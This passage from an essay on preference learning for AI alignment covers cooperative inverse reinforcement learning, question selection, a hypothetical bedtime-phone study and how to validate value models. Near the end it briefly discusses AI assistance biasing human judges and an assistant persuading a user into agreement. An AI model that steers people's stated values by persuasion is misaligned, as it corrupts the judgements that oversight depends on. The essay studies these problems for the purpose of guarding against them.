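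Each response time adds only a little information. Xing calculates that in the experiment with tilted bars, one response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, while one choice carried 0.0001. (A bit is the most a yes-or-no answer can convey.) Even with response times, learning one bit would take at least 29 trials. People also varied sixfold in how reliably they responded to the same difference, so researchers would need to calibrate the measurement for each person.

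A third measurement is what people think of a choice afterwards. Nadia knows more at eight in the morning than she did at midnight, but the fun is over and she is tired, so she may regret scrolling even if it was worth it. It would be better to ask her several times over the following days, including at bedtime, about both the nights she scrolled and the nights she slept.

Asking for reasons can also reveal things that a choice doesn't. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), five computer science students judged how an AI assistant should answer a request. They ranked answers and worked through a display of the decisions behind each one. One student realised only from the display how much they cared that the assistant not seem human. Five students is a very small sample, and the display may have created this concern instead of revealing it. The paper's view is that people's values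 develop as they put them into words.

### Why asking can beat watching

A person who makes coffee in front of a household robot shows it that she wants coffee, but Russell points out that making it efficiently is a poor way to teach. She would do better to explain the steps and show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, and the robot could ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves out this teaching and questioning because it assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching.

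*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats value learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. If she wants coffee, the robot's goal is for her to get it, rather than to have coffee itself.

In one example, a human, here called Ida, and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to Ida and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely. Ida goes first and makes two items. The robot sees what she made, and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

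Suppose θ is 0.49, so Ida slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them. She does better by making one of each:

| Ida makes | Value of her items | The robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

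She gives up 0.02 to tell the robot that she likes the two items about equally, and gains 4.1 from what it does next. If both play optimally, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. When the person wasn't trying to teach the robot, they went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. When the person was teaching, they visited the other good areas too, and the robot then made better decisions on its own. Most behavioural records come from people who were not trying to teach anyone, so they contain few deliberate signals like these.

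But the robot has to interpret the signals correctly. Suppose Ida wants only paperclips but makes one of each out of habit. The robot then makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her, though it could have made 90 paperclips, worth 90. In the grid simulation, the robot did best when it expected people to be fairly good at getting what they want. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, it couldn't tell apart the many different wants that would produce the same route.

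Cooperation therefore doesn't remove the need for a correct model of the person. It adds to what the model must cover, because the robot has to know whether and how she is teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their best solution assumes both players follow an agreed plan, which they call clearly infeasible in reality. The game also assumes that Ida knows her own reward function, but Nadia can't teach an assistant whether she would rather scroll or sleep if she hasn't worked that out herself.

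### Which questions to ask

Choosing questions well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a researcher wants to find the toll at which Marta, the commuter, has no preference between her two roads, and knows only that it is between €0 and €8. The researcher asks which road she would take at €4, then at €2 or €6 depending on her answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to less than a cent. Reaching the same precision with tolls picked at random would take about 2,000 questions.

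This assumes that Marta always answers correctly. In practice she will be least reliable near the toll where she has no preference, which is where most of the method's questions fall. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) therefore looks for informative questions that people can also answer with confidence.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) measured the benefit of choosing questions based on what earlier teaching had missed. In one example, someone shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee. She keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to its distance from a person. The robot detects this from her demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about the person, and assumes that an apple on the table doesn't matter. It then shows her two routes at different distances from the person and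 tells her to focus on that difference.

In simulations where the robot could ask only a few questions, starting from these corrected beliefs improved its performance by up to 30.8% over a standard method of choosing questions. In a study with real users, correcting the robot's beliefs and telling people what to focus on each helped the robot learn what they wanted, and doing both helped more.

The best question to ask also depends on the decision. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) proposes asking clinicians to compare combinations of medical outcomes. Its method chooses the comparisons expected to reveal most about how patients' outcomes under a treatment compare, rather than trying to learn all of a clinician's preferences. An assistant deciding about Nadia's wifi likewise doesn't need to know whether she prefers videos to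 messages.

Xing argues that choosing better questions can't substitute for careful attention from raters, so even the ideal pair of answers to compare won't help if the rater doesn't notice that one is misleading.

### Four hundred people and their phones

A study of 400 people who use their phones in bed could test several explanations at once. To keep the predictions simple, suppose they all behave like Nadia.

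The researchers ask everyone how likely an hour of scrolling is to leave them tired, then tell a random half what tends to happen, based on sleep records. In that half, people who already knew this should keep scrolling as much as before, but people who underestimated the effect should scroll less.

Next, they offer everyone a lock that blocks the phone at bedtime, making the offer to 200 people at noon and to the other 200 at bedtime. About 20% should accept at bedtime under every explanation, but 60% should accept at noon if people are present-biased.

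As with Nadia, a high figure at noon might instead mean that people overrate sleep when they think about who they ought to be. To test this, the researchers offer a small treat, worth 1, for going straight to sleep. Half of the participants get it that night and half the next day. Everyone chooses at bedtime, so an effect that occurs only at noon can't change the choice. Whichever explanation is right, a treat that night should reduce scrolling from 80% to 60%. A treat the next day should work just as well for most people, but present-biased people will value it at only 0.4, and 73% of them will still scroll.

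| Why people scroll | Set the lock at noon | Scroll when the treat comes tomorrow | Scroll after learning the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| They prefer the phone | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| They are present-biased | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| They underestimate how tired they will be | 20% | 60% | 27% |
| They prefer the phone but overrate sleep at noon | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Each explanation predicts a different row. The 40-point gap between noon and bedtime would be about nine times its standard error, and the 13-point gap between the two treats would be nearly three times its own. A real sample would include people who fit different explanations, so the gaps would be smaller. The study would also be better at estimating how common each explanation is than at identifying which one applies to Nadia, which would require offering her the lock repeatedly.

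The study could show that people give less weight to tomorrow when they are in bed, but not that they are wrong to do so. Calling it a mistake requires a normative assumption, which the researchers should publish before they see the results. For example, each participant could spend a week with the lock and a week without it, in random order, and then choose at noon and again at bedtime whether to have it for the following month. The researchers could count scrolling as a mistake for people who choose the lock both times and as a real preference for people who reject it both times, and leave the question open for everyone else.

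Someone who thinks that only the choice at bedtime counts could apply that assumption to the same data and report a different answer. Readers could then see which conclusions depend on the assumption. The researchers would also need an assumption to exclude contrived explanations, such as the idea that people want to be exhausted but are bad at achieving it.

### What a billion logs could add

The explanations all predict the same 80% on an ordinary night, so logs of a billion such nights wouldn't favour any of them. If Nadia received the offer of a lock on ten days and accepted it on six, her decisions alone would favour present bias over a simple preference for the phone by about 45 to 1. (Each lock she sets triples the odds, and each one she declines halves them.)

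Real logs are more varied than this. Some people already set locks, and some lose their connection at eleven one night in a power cut. Researchers could compare what people do before and after such events. But people who set a lock unprompted probably differ from those who don't, and the logs don't record what anyone believed or whether they were glad afterwards.

The logs would be much better for showing how scrolling changes with age, season or working hours. They would also include many shift workers and new parents, while a study of 400 might have only a handful. The 400 would also be volunteers, who may worry about their phones more than most people do. Researchers could use the small study to learn which patterns in the logs go with wanting a lock, and look for those patterns in everyone else's logs. They would need to check the result on a second sample, because a pattern that signals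 regret in an office worker may mean nothing in a nurse who works nights.

### Combining people and their judgements

Suppose a phone maker is using the study to decide whether new phones should come with the lock on. If 45% of participants keep the lock both times, 35% reject it both times and 20% change their minds, the result doesn't determine the default. The company could follow the largest group, ask every buyer, or leave the lock off because removing a restriction is a nuisance. It should choose the rule before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick whichever rule gives the answer they like.

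Most of this work is behavioural science. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls for much more of it. The paper argues that human judgements are critical at every stage of training and checking AI systems, but that researchers have paid strikingly little attention to how people make them.

Voudouris and colleagues identify five bottlenecks. People's judgements are biased and depend on context, their values conflict, and their attention is limited. They also have limited ability to work out what would have happened otherwise and to check work that requires more expertise than they have. The phone study is meant to reduce two of these problems. Participants answer the same question at noon and at bedtime, and they live with the lock instead of having to imagine it.

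AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research questions, suggests experiments on how to get better judgements from raters. For example, developers could give more weight to confident raters, pool several people's answers, or let raters discuss an answer before they score it. They could also give raters more time, but each rater would then produce fewer ratings. AISI asks whether that helps or hurts overall. It also asks whether people who can question an AI system ask the questions that would expose its errors.

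These questions assume that each answer has a quality that somebody could in principle discover. This is reasonable for computer code. If raters disagree about whether a program will crash, at least one of them is wrong, and confidence may help to show which. But two people who disagree about bedtime may both be right about themselves. If the phone maker gave more weight to confident answers, someone certain that everybody should be asleep by eleven would influence the default more than someone who could see both sides.

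### Tests that could fail

Researchers can test a method on simulated people whose wants and biases they already know. They could create 1,000 simulated Nadias, half who prefer the phone and half who are present-biased. If the method has only their choices on ordinary nights, it should report that it can't tell the two groups apart. If it confidently sorts them anyway, it has failed, even if it happens to get many of them right. Once it also has their decisions at noon, it should be able to separate them.

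Passing a test on simulated users would show that the method works on people who behave like them. Merker and colleagues' simulated users ignore some features of the task entirely and, when the robot tells them what to focus on, attend to nothing else. Their method assumes this behavior, so the simulations don't test how it handles real users who are still worrying about another feature, such as a laptop. The study with real users is therefore important. In a stricter simulation, one team would invent the biases and another would try to work out what the simulated users want without knowing those biases.

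A harder test is predicting choices after an intervention. The researchers could fit their model to the lock decisions, publish its predictions for the treats, and then run that part of the study. They would have to choose an intervention for which the competing models predict different choices. Putting the phone in the kitchen, for example, might lower the value of scrolling by 1, but a present-biased person and a person who simply prefers the phone would both then scroll on 60% of nights, so the result wouldn't show which model was right.

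A model that passes a well-chosen test has captured something that stays the same when the situation changes. It still may not have separated what people want from the mistakes they make, because reversing both the wants and the planner that turns them into actions would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

The remaining test is **agreement with considered judgement**. The researchers would tell each participant what the model had inferred about her and ask whether she agreed after time to think. If most people rejected their results, the method would have failed to recover values they endorse. If most agreed, it would at least show that they recognised themselves, though people may also do so in a flattering description that fits almost anyone. To check for this, the researchers could show each participant her own result and a stranger's, both unlabelled.

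Agreement is less reliable when the question is hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people's approval of hard-to-judge research doesn't indicate that it is correct. Giving people AI help can make this worse. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that people who had AI help on tasks such as spotting deception made mistakes more like the AI's own than people without help did. The study's records don't establish that people were randomly assigned to the two groups, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

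If an assistant explains to Nadia why she really wants the lock, and she then agrees, the researchers may have measured how persuasive the assistant is. They could ask for her opinion before she hears the assistant's. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its conclusion. The researchers could also randomly assign half the participants to an assistant that argues for the lock and the other half to one that argues against it. If people mostly agreed with whichever assistant they had talked to, their agreement would not be evidence of what they value.
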